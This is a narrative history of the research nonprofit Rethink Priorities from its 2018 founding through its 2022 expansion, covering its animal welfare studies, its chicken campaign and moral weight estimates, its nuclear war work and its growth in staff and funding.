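# Rethink Priorities from its founding in 2018 through its expansion

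## 2017–2018: two founders and a six-month trial

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research organisation that advises foundations, donors and charities on where money and work do the most good. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded it in January 2018. Wildeford then used the surname Hurford, which appears on the organisation's early publications. Its staff now work on animal welfare, global health, artificial intelligence and surveys, partly on commission for large funders and partly on their own agenda.

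The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. They use the term "cause area" for a broad problem to which a donor might give, such as global health or animal welfare, and "cause prioritisation" for research that compares these problems or ways of tackling one of them. Some members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority and so worry about events, such as nuclear war, that could cut that future short.

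Much of the movement's money comes from a few large institutions. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, later became Rethink Priorities' main funder. A new project often cannot take such money directly because it is not yet a legal entity. Instead, an established charity can act as its fiscal sponsor, receiving the grants and handling payroll and legal duties for it. Rethink Priorities' fiscal sponsor was Rethink Charity, which Hurford had co-founded.

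### The founders and the gap they saw

Davis came to research through starting charities. In a 2020 interview, *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, he said he joined the Charity Science Foundation as an intern in the summer of 2015, unsure whether this would be his career. The internship led to a job helping start Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found new charities. He then co-founded Charity Science Health, which texted new parents in India to remind them to have their children vaccinated, and ran its cost-effectiveness analyses. According to the profile *Marcus Davis*, a charity he had helped incubate merged with another to become Suvita, which has since sent 40 million vaccination reminders.

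Hurford was a data scientist in Chicago who had been reviewing and writing research on cause prioritisation since 2013. He sat on the boards of Charity Science and Animal Charity Evaluators. Both men had ties to the movement's local groups. Davis had run Effective Altruism Chicago and had worked with the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), a Rethink Charity project that supports such groups around the world. Rethink Charity's other projects included Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which ran workshops in schools.

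By 2017 Wildeford and Davis were at what they later called a "crossroads". In *Five Years of Rethink Priorities* (2023), they recall being convinced that the welfare of farmed and wild animals mattered a great deal, but not knowing which ways of helping animals worked. They also thought "hits-based" giving was important, but had no empirical way to compare it with the safer options recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell recommends health programmes with strong evidence behind them, so a donor can be fairly confident of the result. A hits-based donor backs many projects that may well fail, hoping that a few will succeed on a large enough scale to make up for the rest.

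They planned to apply the methods of global health research to problems where hardly anyone had used them. Davis writes in *Rethink Priorities 2025 results, 2026 plans, and funding needs* that too few organisations were doing the rigorous comparisons donors need to divide their money well. He had seen this gap at Charity Science, where he and his colleagues kept a long list of potentially important questions and had no one to answer them. Founding an organisation came out well in a spreadsheet he made before leaving, which compared possible careers by salary, likely impact, and his estimate of what each employer would do if it hired someone else.

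### A second attempt, without a funder

In 2016, two years before the launch, Wildeford, Davis and a few others began something very like Rethink Priorities. They did some initial work, failed to win sustained funding, and gave up for more than a year. Wildeford described the attempt in a reply to Dickens's *What are some high-EV but failed EA projects?* (2022), a forum thread about failed projects with a high expected value. Asked what changed, he named the founders' longer track record and a movement with more money to give. He also said that in 2016 they had looked for funding at the outset, whereas in 2018 they funded themselves for six months and asked for money once they had work to show.

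The founders could cover their own costs partly because the project was so small. Davis worked on it full-time. Hurford kept his data science job and spent about ten hours a week on the project, which he thought was too little for any existing organisation to want to hire him.

Davis could have taken a job elsewhere, and a reader of the launch announcement asked why the pair had not joined an established research group. They had considered Open Philanthropy and Animal Charity Evaluators. They answered that on their own they could follow any question they liked, and they did not yet know whose research agenda they agreed with. They also disliked how slowly existing organisations published and how little of the discussion about cause prioritisation took place in public. Even if the project failed, they would have something to show a future employer.

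Another reader doubted the plan, commenting that prioritisation research is difficult and that neither Hurford nor Rethink Charity's projects had a record of producing important ideas in it, unlike two groups at Oxford, the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. This was a fair objection, and only published work could answer it. The reader also asked whether the founders had checked with either group what would be useful. They had not, and the reply was "Give us a moment to establish a track record first."

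### The launch principles

The founders introduced the project to the movement on 2 March 2018, about two months after starting it. In *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, Hurford and Davis (2018) promised "highly empirical and transparent" research on neglected causes and set out the principles they meant to work by.

Several of these concerned speed. The founders would break research into short pieces, which they called "minimal publishing units", and aim for a first publication about a month after starting research. Short pieces are easier for others to build on, and they bring criticism early, before a mistaken assumption has wasted a year's work. But a month leaves little time to answer a hard question accurately. That mattered little while nobody relied on the answers, and the founders later moved away from the rule as more money came to depend on their work.

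The founders preferred finding new opportunities to producing more ranked lists of old ones. They argued that the existing ranking methods were uncertain and that refining them would probably do less good than finding a direction the movement had overlooked. They doubted that they could persuade anyone to adopt a new top cause, and thought it more feasible to show a funder something the funder had never considered. They also planned to prioritize new findings over summaries of other people's work, and to choose questions on which they had some hope of progress.

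In the last principles, Hurford and Davis committed to following up on all their research, including by surveying readers about its influence. They would test the project for six months and then change course if necessary, and they would close it completely if they could see no impact after the first year. If their research did not improve other people's decisions, they planned to find different work.

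New charities rarely promise in public to close, and the promise showed donors that the founders were prepared to be wrong. But Hurford and Davis did not define a discernible impact or say who would judge it, so in practice the decision stayed with the two people who most wanted the project to succeed. They judged the project useful and carried on. In December 2018 they adopted a firmer test for 2019: at least four people or institutions, each granting $50,000 or more that year, should cite Rethink Priorities' research as a factor in their decisions.

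### Vaccines as the first test case

The founders began with vaccines, although they cared a great deal about animals. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, Davis said they chose the topic because there was plenty of data but little analysis of it from an effective altruist's point of view. The two had also learned their methods in global health. Vaccine research is a speculative investment with a long record, so it was good practice for the kind of comparison they had failed to make in 2017.

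The first two pieces appeared before the launch, on 24 and 26 February 2018. One covered the cost of researching and developing a vaccine, and the other covered the cost of rolling one out. Together these make up the total cost, but to estimate cost-effectiveness, an analyst also needs to know how likely the research is to succeed and how much good a successful vaccine would do.

The arithmetic is short. Let R be the cost of research and development, p the chance that it yields a working vaccine, L the cost of the roll-out, and H the number of years of healthy life that the vaccine would save. The funders pay R whatever happens, but they pay L only if the research works. The expected cost of saving one healthy year is therefore:

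(R + pL) ÷ pH

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that research costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of success, that a roll-out costs $2 billion, and that the vaccine would save 20 million healthy years. The expected cost is then $600 per healthy year. Suppose also that each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a modest error for a vaccine that does not yet exist. A healthy year costs about $88 if every error is in the funder's favour, and $4,400 if every error goes the other way. Across that fiftyfold range, the vaccine may go from one of the best things a donor could buy to a poor one.

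The four errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction, so analysts commonly give each input a range of plausible values, have a computer draw from those ranges thousands of times, and look at the spread of the answers. A donor can learn more from that spread than from the single figure of $600, and can also see which input is worth another month of research.

Published figures for the cost of developing a medicine often include the money spent on candidates that failed. An analyst who uses such a figure for R and then also accounts for the chance of failure through p counts the failures twice, which makes the research look much more expensive than it is.

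A text-message programme raises fewer of these difficulties, because its managers know what a message costs and can compare vaccination rates among families who do and do not receive one. Animal welfare raises more, because there are no decades of budgets to consult for campaigns to change how companies treat chickens, and no agreed unit for measuring a hen's welfare comparable to the healthy year used for people. In their launch agenda, Hurford and Davis described the vaccine work as a way to learn to apply cost-effectiveness methods in uncertain domains, and named corporate campaigns for animals as the next subject. They had finished the vaccine study by the end of 2018.

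### PriorityWiki and the EA Survey

Another project that year, PriorityWiki, went badly. It was meant to be a shared online reference summarising existing research on prioritisation, and it attracted some press when it opened. But it needed many volunteers, whom somebody had to recruit and organise. Wildeford and Davis later listed it among their failures and called it "likely predictably unsuccessful". They had not been well placed to coordinate volunteers, and they had not worked out beforehand how likely the project was to succeed, what it would take to maintain, or how valuable success would be. Rethink Priorities gave the same account in its July 2023 review.

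The mistake is a little surprising in people who made such estimates for a living. PriorityWiki also didn't fit well with their launch principles, because its whole purpose was to summarise existing work, and the founders had said they would prioritise new findings over that.

The EA Survey, an annual questionnaire about the effective altruism movement's members, has lasted much longer. It covers topics including how they first heard of effective altruism and what they give. Rethink Charity, the parent organisation, had run the survey before Rethink Priorities existed. In March 2018, according to Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 03/2018* (2018), that year's edition was still a Rethink Charity project, and the organisation was recruiting volunteers to help with it. David Moss, Rethink Charity's director of research, had worked on the survey for several years. He was a philosophy graduate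 and academic researcher in moral psychology. Moss became the first person to join the founders at Rethink Priorities, and the survey work moved there too. By December the team had published five posts on the 2018 results.

The survey gave a very young organisation something that other groups already wanted. In an exchange beneath the launch announcement, for example, a reader complained that a funder had spent $60,000 on a new version of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Rethink Charity's head of development replied that, according to the 2017 survey, LessWrong had until recently been one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism.

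### From two people to ten

During 2018 the founders shifted their attention towards animals. One of the three pieces ready at launch was a report on a visit to animal farms in rural Zambia, and later that year they began a long review of the evidence on whether invertebrates can feel. Davis explained in *Q&A with Marcus Davis* that few researchers worked on animal welfare compared with global health, or even longtermism, so an extra one could expect to achieve more. He noted in 2020 that even Open Philanthropy had only three people working on animals full-time. The team planned to spend most of its time on animals in 2019, and that December Rethink Priorities put the share at 80%.

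To do this work the founders held a large hiring round in the second half of their first year's work, after Moss had joined, and took on seven researchers:

| Researcher | Background |
|---|---|
| Kim Cuddington | Ecology and mathematical modelling |
| Neil Dullaghan | Political science |
| Derek Foster | Public health and health economics |
| Luisa Rodriguez | Cost-effectiveness evaluation, including at GiveWell |
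| Jason Schukraft | Philosophy |
| Saulius Šimčikas | Programming; an internship at Animal Charity Evaluators |
| Daniela R. Waldhorn | Social psychology; work for two animal charities |

Including Davis, Hurford and Moss, the team then had ten people. A team that grows fivefold in a year usually runs short of managers. Rethink Priorities' staff later said they avoided this because they were lucky to start with three senior people who could supervise others straight away.

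Funding was the tighter constraint. By mid-December 2018, the founders had hired a staff of ten and raised about $153,000, roughly a third of their 2019 budget of about $447,000.

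## 2019–2020: animal welfare research and legal independence

Over the next two years Rethink Priorities doubled its spending and became an independent charity, while most of its research concerned animals. Rethink Priorities (2020) reported that the team spent 72% of its time on farmed and wild animals, down from 80% the year before (Rethink Priorities, 2019). Another 9% went to research on the effective altruism movement, 8% to longtermism and 11% to other projects. Because the staff grew from eight full-time equivalents (a measure that counts two half-time workers as one) to 13 in 2020, the time spent on animals still rose, from roughly six full-time equivalents to nine.

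Few researchers worked on animal welfare, as Davis had noted, and animal charities were making expensive decisions with little evidence. Since about 2015 they had put much of their money into corporate campaigns, which press food companies to promise better conditions for chickens. Nobody knew how many companies would keep those promises. People knew even less about other animals. The team's 48 pieces from 2019 covered subjects such as fish raised for release into the wild and rodents killed to feed pet snakes.

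Funding probably also affected the balance between animal welfare and other research. In 2020 the organisation said that its growth outside animal welfare depended too heavily on one source, EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants.

### The invertebrate sentience review

Between May 2018 and June 2019, Waldhorn, Davis, Hurford and Schukraft reviewed the scientific evidence on whether invertebrates, such as insects, crabs and octopuses, can feel pleasure and pain. Invertebrates far outnumber vertebrates, so even a modest chance that they suffer could change how an animal charity should spend its money. But the evidence is scattered. A study of how cockroaches navigate may bear on whether they are conscious, but a search for "invertebrate welfare" would not find it. In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had suggested that someone collect such studies in one reference work.

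The most complete earlier table, which Sneddon and colleagues published in 2014, covered 17 features in seven very broad groups of animals. They marked a feature as present in insects as a whole if a single species showed it. The table could therefore show insects with all 17 features even if no species had more than one. Schukraft, who explained the new method for Rethink Priorities, also thought 17 features were too few, because with a short list researchers have to decide in advance which theory of consciousness to trust.

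He and his colleagues chose 53 features in eight areas: anatomy, reactions to harm, learning, cognitive sophistication, trade-offs between motives, moods, responses to drugs, and navigation. They left out abilities that no invertebrate could show, such as language. They then looked for each feature in 18 groups of organisms, 12 of them invertebrates. The others included humans, cows and chickens, which most people consider conscious, and plants, bacteria-like organisms and other simple life forms, which most people do not. These comparisons help readers judge the features. For example, cows fail the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection, so an insect's failure is weak evidence that it isn't conscious.

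The researchers estimated the probability that each organism had each feature. They entered "likely no" for below 25%, "lean no" for 25–50%, "lean yes" for 50–75% and "likely yes" for above 75%. They used "unknown" where they found no evidence, as Waldhorn explained in introducing the table for Rethink Priorities, and "not observed" where indirect studies might have revealed the feature but had not.

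Waldhorn also wrote up the results by animal for Rethink Priorities. Some of them were:

| Animal | "Likely yes" or "lean yes" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | 71.4% | 20.4% |
| Honey bees | 63.3% | 30.6% |
| Octopuses | 63.2% | 28.6% |
| Crabs | 57.2% | 36.7% |
| *C. elegans*, a tiny worm | 40.8% | 44.9% |

In one of the experiments behind these figures, researchers put 90 shore crabs in a brightly lit arena with two dark shelters and gave half of them an electric shock in the shelter they chose. Most of the shocked crabs went back to the same shelter and received a second shock. Many then switched, and they kept avoiding the first shelter after the shocks had stopped. Fruit flies will endure shocks to reach a cue that they associate with alcohol. The evidence for honey bees was more mixed. Injured bees did not drink more of a solution containing morphine, although an animal in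 pain might be expected to.

The percentages are a poor guide to which animals feel more. Fruit flies come out ahead of octopuses largely because laboratories have studied them so much. Animals with more "unknown" entries tended to have fewer features found (a correlation of −0.86). The two exceptions were *C. elegans* and sea hares, which scientists have studied heavily without finding strong signs of consciousness. Waldhorn reported in a companion piece for Rethink Priorities that the team found no evidence either way in 43.6% of cases across the 12 invertebrate groups.

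More research would fill those gaps, but it would not by itself settle whether an animal feels. There is no accepted theory of which features consciousness requires, so nobody knows how much weight, if any, each of the 53 deserves. Davis was surprised to find that simple conditioned learning occurs in single-celled organisms, and even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine, and he largely disregarded such learning as evidence. Journals may also favour surprising findings about clever insects. The team also kept one weakness of the earlier table. If a single species had a feature, the team still credited it to the whole group, though most of the groups were now much narrower.

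Readers still wanted a number. One asked for an overall "sentience score" for each animal, and another said the research was hard to use without one. The four researchers had split evenly on whether to give numbers. They agreed to wait several months before publishing their personal views, and *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience*, by Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues, set out both sides. Hurford and Davis gave probabilities. Hurford thought readers deserved to know his beliefs as clearly as possible, and that numbers would make disagreements more precise. Waldhorn gave only a ranking, which among the invertebrates put octopuses at the top and earthworms, *C. elegans* and jellyfish at the bottom.

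Schukraft gave no estimates. He expected people to copy the numbers into cost-effectiveness models and ignore the warnings, because "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". He also argued that a probability of sentience is of little use on its own. If insects had a 25% chance of being sentient and birds 95%, a donor choosing between them would still need to know how a day of an insect's life compares in value with a day of a bird's. The later Moral Weight Project built on this review and took up that question.

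Later academic work supports some of the team's caution. In a review of octopuses and their relatives, Schnell and colleagues judged that octopuses met seven of eight criteria for sentience. Where an animal fell short of a criterion, they lacked positive evidence that it met the criterion, but they were never confident that it failed.

### What a dollar does for chickens

The other major study of 2019, *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Šimčikas, 2019), assumed that chickens can suffer and estimated what charities had achieved with all their corporate campaigns for chickens from 2005 through 2018. Some campaigns asked companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Others asked for better treatment of broilers, the chickens raised for meat, including a switch to breeds that generally grow more slowly.

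For each kind of bird, the calculation multiplies the number that the promises cover by the share of promises kept and the number of years the effect lasts, and then divides by the cost. Šimčikas had few firm figures, so he gave each input a range that he was 90% confident contained the truth:

| Input | Hens | Broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Birds covered each year | 240–390 million | 330 million–1.3 billion |
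| Share actually affected | 48–84% | 1–94%, average 24% |
| Years the effect lasts | 4–36, average 15 | 4–36, average 15 |
| Cost of the campaigns | $36–84 million | $16–42 million |

The bird numbers are based largely on unpublished estimates by Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy. The hen figure already excludes 79–180 million hens that Šimčikas thought would have been cage-free without any campaign. The costs include undercover farm investigations as well as the campaigns.

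Round numbers from the middle of each range show how the calculation works. If companies keep their promises for 66% of 300 million hens, and the effect lasts 15 years, the campaigns improve about 3 billion years of hen life. At a cost of $60 million, that is about 50 years per dollar. A broiler lives about 45 days, or an eighth of a year, so 800 million broilers a year live about 100 million years in total. If companies keep 24% of their promises for 15 years, the campaigns improve about 360 million years of broiler life, or 12 per dollar at a cost of $29 million. Together, the two kinds of campaign improve about 37 years of life per dollar. Šimčikas used software that draws repeatedly from the full ranges, and got 9 to 120 years per dollar.

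The estimate depends most on how long the effect lasts. One reader calculated that this duration accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result. Using a flat five years, Bollard's deliberately cautious figure, cut the estimate to between 7.5 and 24 years of life per dollar. Šimčikas replied that nobody knew the right value, and described all such figures, including his own, as "basically guesses that look more legitimate than they should".

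He also left out the future cost of making companies keep their promises, and assumed that advocates would do nothing expensive to enforce them. Advocates probably would spend money on enforcement, so the calculation is a little artificial. To test whether the conclusion depended on generous assumptions, he took the worst end of every range, counted no benefit to broilers, and added the cost of related political campaigns and another $200 million for enforcement. The result was still 1.25 years of hen life per dollar.

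This is good evidence that the campaigns reached many birds cheaply. It is weaker evidence of how much better off the birds are, because a year "affected" means a year in changed conditions, which can still involve suffering. Slower-growing broilers also take longer to reach the same weight, so farmers may need to keep more of them alive at any time. Šimčikas listed dozens of such complications and admitted that most of what he knew came from people who ran or supported the campaigns.

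The estimate is an average over past spending, but a donor also needs to know what the next dollar will do. Charities may already have won the easiest promises. A reader later quoted Open Philanthropy's view that the next dollar spent on farmed animals achieved about a fifth as much as Šimčikas's average. Šimčikas answered that he had probably underestimated how long the effects last, and that he had never checked his guesses about whether promises were kept. In a later, more detailed estimate, which he could not publish, he put chicken welfare reforms in 2019–2020 at 65 years of life per dollar. This figure is also an average, and it falls within his original range.

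### Nuclear war and the first longtermist work

Luisa Rodriguez led the organisation's first longtermist project, a series on nuclear war that she wrote under Carl Shulman's supervision. She first asked which nuclear wars would be worst when weighted by their likelihood. Four more pieces on a war between the United States and Russia covered whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike, how many people the exchange would kill directly, how bad a nuclear winter would be, and how likely such a war is.

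These questions depend on one another. A country can retaliate only with the weapons that survive the first strike, and the size of the exchange affects how many people die immediately and how much smoke burning cities produce. In a nuclear winter, that smoke blocks sunlight and ruins harvests far from the fighting.

Rodriguez left in early 2020 for the Forethought Foundation, another research group, before the project was finished. This left the longtermist work, which had depended heavily on her, without a lead. Rethink Priorities restarted it later that year with three hires: Michael Aird, who had done longtermist research elsewhere; David Rhys Bernard, an economist interested in how reliably people can affect the distant future; and Linchuan Zhang, a forecaster. They planned to finish the nuclear project, including an assessment of how far treaties could reduce the risk.

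### Did anyone act on the research?

The founders' goal for 2019 was to have at least four large funders cite their research. The 2019 annual report says the research influenced seven donations, but does not say who made them, how large they were, or whether the goal was met.

The seven donations come from *Rethink Priorities Impact Survey* (Dullaghan, 2019), a survey of donors and decision-makers. Of the 47 respondents, 57% said the research had changed their beliefs. They also reported 13 cases in which it had inspired further research, but none had hired anyone or started a charity because of it. Dullaghan warned against taking the precise results too seriously, since the sample was small and some respondents mattered far more than others. A large grantmaker, for example, can direct more money than dozens of small donors.

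Other evidence from that year was similar. Charity Entrepreneurship used Šimčikas's separate research on companies' broken promises when it recommended a new charity to hold companies to them, but nobody founded one. One of Rethink Priorities' chief executives later wrote that several organisations had taken the chicken estimate seriously but mostly carried on with what they were already doing. Confirming that a popular approach works is useful to funders, but it is hard to count as changing a decision.

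Hurford and Davis had once promised to close the project if they saw no impact. They concluded that too few of the right people were reading the work, and began contacting funders and charity leaders directly. In 2020 they ran polls for Mercy for Animals, The Humane League and the Humane Society of the United States, and helped these groups refine their messages. A charity is much more likely to use a poll it asked for than a long report it comes across online.

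Seventy of 131 people replied to the 2020 survey, but the organisation kept the results for internal use and offered its analysis to funders on request. It had promised respondents confidentiality so that they would be frank. Outsiders could therefore no longer check the results, which was awkward for founders who had made transparency one of their principles. Rethink Priorities claimed only to have influenced some donors and at least one farmed animal organisation, and to have given significant help to at least two others.

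### Leaving Rethink Charity

In December 2019 Hurford and Davis announced that Rethink Priorities would separate from Rethink Charity, its fiscal sponsor, a change both organisations wanted. Sharing the sponsor's legal status and operations staff had made sense when Rethink Priorities had two or three people, but it now had ten and accounted for a growing part of the sponsor's staff and budget. Leaving would make it easier to accept donations and reduce the workload of Rethink Charity's operations team.

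Rethink Priorities became a separate US charity in July 2020. It had already kept its own budget and raised its own money, so the main change was in who was legally responsible for it. Oversight passed to a new board of five:

- Vicky Bond, managing director of The Humane League UK
- Marcus A. Davis
- Ozzie Gooen, co-founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute
- Luisa Rodriguez, by then at the Forethought Foundation
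- Cameron Meyer Shorb, deputy director of Wild Animal Initiative

The members knew the field well, but they had ties to the organisation they oversaw. Davis was one of its two executive directors, Rodriguez had worked there until that year, and Bond ran the British branch of a charity that used its polling.

The organisation also needed its own administrators. Hurford left his data science job to work full-time in March 2020, Abraham Rowe joined as director of operations in May, and Janique Behman became director of development in November. These changes and the hiring of five researchers brought the staff from 10 people in 2019 to 16 in 2020. Spending was about $400,000 in 2019, and in November 2020 the organisation forecast about $833,000 for that year, although a later report gives about $750,000 a year. More than 350 people applied for the research role in 2020, and the organisation turned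 away many strong candidates because it could not afford to hire them.

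## 2021–2022: new departments and rapid hiring

In 2021 Rethink Priorities began building teams for global health and for AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. Its chief strategy analyst, Kieran Greig (2022), wrote in *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* that "key stakeholders in the EA community" had requested this. Greig did not name them, but Open Philanthropy paid for the first global health reports, was the intended reader of the AI team's work, and became the main client for commissioned research.

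The organisation doubled its staff in a year and more than tripled its spending:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, without contractors | 28 | 58 |
| Full-time equivalents | 24.75 | 55 |
| Spending, as forecast each November | $2.1 million | $7.5 million |
| Time on animal welfare | 61% | 36% |
| Time on longtermism | 23% | 36% |
| Time on global health | 9% | 17% |
| Time on surveys and the EA movement | 8% | 10% |
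| Time on other research | 8% | – |

Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* lists total expenses of $2.03 million for 2021 and $7.73 million for 2022. The 2022 figure includes spending on outside projects that Rethink Priorities had begun to sponsor. About 30 contractors also worked for the organisation during 2022.

Longtermism gained the most staff time in 2021, growing from an estimated five or six full-time equivalents to about 20. Global health grew faster in proportion, from about two to nine. Animal welfare grew from about 14 to 20 but no longer accounted for a majority of staff time. These estimates come from applying Rethink Priorities' published time shares to its whole staff. They are rough because the shares for 2021 add up to 109%, perhaps because some projects counted towards two areas.

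### The 2021 interviews and the turn to commissions

In autumn 2021 the staff interviewed leaders of organisations that used their research or that they hoped would use it. The staff concluded that they had helped about half of these leaders improve at least one important decision. For another quarter it was too early to tell, because the staff had not yet produced anything relevant to them. The research had not helped the remaining quarter in the way the staff had hoped.

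These results were tentative because some interviews had not yet taken place. Rethink Priorities promised the interviewees confidentiality and did not publish how many people it interviewed, so a quarter could mean three people or a dozen. The criticisms are more informative. Some interviewees said the researchers spent a lot of time on analysis that wasn't relevant to any particular decision, and some wanted the staff to present findings to them directly.

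Commissioned research largely avoids the first problem, because the client already has a decision to make. About a third of the roughly 60 pieces of research in 2022 were commissioned. However, the client chooses the question and often keeps the findings private. Much of the commissioned work on global health and AI stayed unpublished that year, some of it only because nobody had found time to prepare it for publication. Hurford and Davis had complained in 2018 that too little discussion of cause prioritisation was public, but their own organisation was now adding to the private discussion.

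### Global health and the charter cities dispute

The global health department grew out of a pilot funded by Open Philanthropy, under the supervision of Jason Schukraft, who had worked on the invertebrate review. It looked for programmes that might do as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, even if the evidence for them was weaker. One early report concluded that reducing lead exposure might meet that standard.

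In 2022 the department completed 15 projects, 12 of them for Open Philanthropy. One compared the harm of a year of severe depression with that of a lost year of life. Others covered high blood pressure, weather forecasting in poorer countries, and large cash prizes for inventions. Rethink Priorities believes the forecasting report helped lead Open Philanthropy to recommend that GiveWell add forecasts to a study of digital advice for farmers, and to offer to pay for the addition.

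The department's most disputed report, by David Rhys Bernard and Schukraft, appeared in June 2021. It was about charter cities, which are new cities on mostly empty land where the host country allows different laws, courts and business rules. Supporters hope that better rules will attract investment and lift residents out of poverty. They also hope that the cities will try out new ways of governing and that the host country will copy what works, as China did after Shenzhen succeeded.

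No full charter city exists, so Bernard and Schukraft looked at special economic zones, areas with lower taxes or lighter regulation. Most zones grow about as fast as the country around them, and no set of policies reliably makes them grow faster. Rethink Priorities estimated that charter cities would return 127 times the money spent on them over 50 years, compared with about 1,000 times for GiveWell's top charities. It put the chance of exceeding 1,000 times at 5% and the chance of a negative return at 40–50%. The other two benefits might be larger, but the researchers thought that cheaper reform zones, which need no new city, could provide most of them.

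Mark Lutter of the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes such cities, had commented on a draft and still found the final version too pessimistic. Writing for the institute, he objected to the comparison with ordinary zones. Shenzhen's zone covered more than 320 square kilometres and ran most of its own affairs, so it was much closer to a charter city. He gave a charter city a 20% chance of growing about six percentage points a year faster than its host country. Bernard and Schukraft had taken early failures in Madagascar and Honduras as a sign that charter cities are hard to establish. Lutter drew the opposite lesson, because the economist Paul Romer had made progress in both countries almost alone and on a small budget, and Honduras had since approved three zones.

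The researchers replied that relying on Shenzhen alone was cherry-picking. The best comparison would be with all large, self-governing zones that host several industries, but they had found no study of that group. Another weakness in Lutter's argument about size is that two of the most promising Honduran projects were starting on about 0.25 square kilometres, while ordinary zones cover between 0.5 and 10, as the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out.

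The growth rate matters so much because it compounds. If the host country grows at 2% a year and the city at 8%, incomes in the city will be about 17 times those in the rest of the country after 50 years. If the city grows only 2.5 points faster than the country, the top of the institute's earlier range, they will be a little over three times as high. The 17-fold gap requires 50 years of fast growth, which zones have generally struggled to keep up, though Lutter is right that a few cities have grown at such rates. Bernard and Schukraft's caution about the direct benefits therefore seems reasonable. They were much less sure about the indirect benefits and asked supporters to make a fuller case for them.

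### Animal welfare and the Moral Weight Project

The animal welfare department took in much of The Humane League Labs, the research wing of a large animal charity, including its director, Jacob Peacock. It also hired an entomologist, Meghan Barrett, and advised dozens of European groups before negotiations on new EU rules for farmed animals. In 2021 the staff said this advice had moved several million dollars, about half of which would otherwise have gone unspent, but they would not name the donors or recipients. Two years later Rethink Priorities said its discussions with the groups had shaped how they allocated over $1 million. The two figures may not cover the same money, and outsiders cannot check either one.

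The department's most ambitious work was the Moral Weight Project, which took up Schukraft's question of how to compare the value of different animals' lives. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the writing. The project's central idea is the welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst an animal can feel at any one time. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* compares welfare to water and animals to buckets of different sizes. In this analogy, a given amount of welfare counts the same in any animal, but some animals can have more of it than others.

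This picture depends on several assumptions. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare. They also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, that pleasures and pains of equal intensity matter equally, and that the aim is to produce as much welfare as possible.

A made-up example shows how a welfare range helps a donor. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, with human welfare running from −50 to 50 and hen welfare from −5 to 5. Suppose also that a hen in a cage is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and a hen in a cage-free barn is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. Moving a hen from the cage to the barn then gains 1.25 points a year. A year of healthy human life counts as 50 points, so the gain equals 0.025 healthy human years, and moving 40 hens for a year does as much good as adding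 one year of healthy human life.

The project's introduction used the same numbers but got half that value for helping hens, because it followed a common health measure in assuming that no human life is worse than death. That philosophical choice puts all 100 points of the human range above zero.

Estimating the ranges themselves took four steps:

1. The researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options.
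2. They listed traits that should vary with those functions, such as the ability to drop a habit that no longer brings a reward.
3. Twelve academic contractors searched the scientific literature for 95 such traits in 11 farmed species.
4. The team combined the findings in several models and drew from them repeatedly to get a range of results.

The team then made two adjustments. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, which may mean that they experience more in each second, so the researchers gave this possibility some weight. They also reduced each figure to reflect the chance that the animal feels nothing at all. In January 2023 Fischer, in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates*, published the results, in which a human's range is 1. They included:

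| Animal | Middle estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |

The figure for chickens compares how intensely a chicken and a person can feel at a given moment. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

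Even so, the figures could give funders who accept them a strong reason to move money from people to animals. The corporate campaigns Šimčikas studied affected roughly 50 years of hen life per dollar. At the made-up gain of 0.025, that is worth more than one healthy human year per dollar, and a chicken's estimated range is over three times the one in the example.

Many readers rejected the hedonist assumption that only feelings count toward welfare. If friendship, knowledge or achievement also count, the method misses much of what makes a human life go well. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on almost any theory, so another theory would probably change the gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. Rethink Priorities later suggested that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures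 by about two thirds, which would leave chickens at about 0.11, still high enough to matter to a donor.

The evidence is a more serious weakness. Studies rarely show that an animal lacks a trait, and for many species, especially invertebrates, nobody has looked. The researchers called it a "good objection" that their figures were therefore probably too high, but they did not know how much to lower them. They also found it implausible that bees should outrank salmon, but left the result unchanged because any correction would have been arbitrary. The high end of the estimate for chickens is more than 400 times the low end. Fischer and colleagues described the numbers as placeholders, and funders should treat them that way. Oxford University Press later published the method as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which Fischer announced in *New Open Access Book*.

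### Surveys for private clients

David Moss's survey department still ran the yearly EA Survey, but by 2022 it did most of its work at the request of other organisations. It completed more than 15 substantial paid commissions in a year. Some clients wanted to know, sometimes within 24 to 48 hours, which advertisement or description of effective altruism appealed most to the public. Others wanted an analysis of their own data. The team also worked with 1Day Sooner, a group that supports medical trials in which volunteers agree to be infected, to study what experts and the public thought of such trials.

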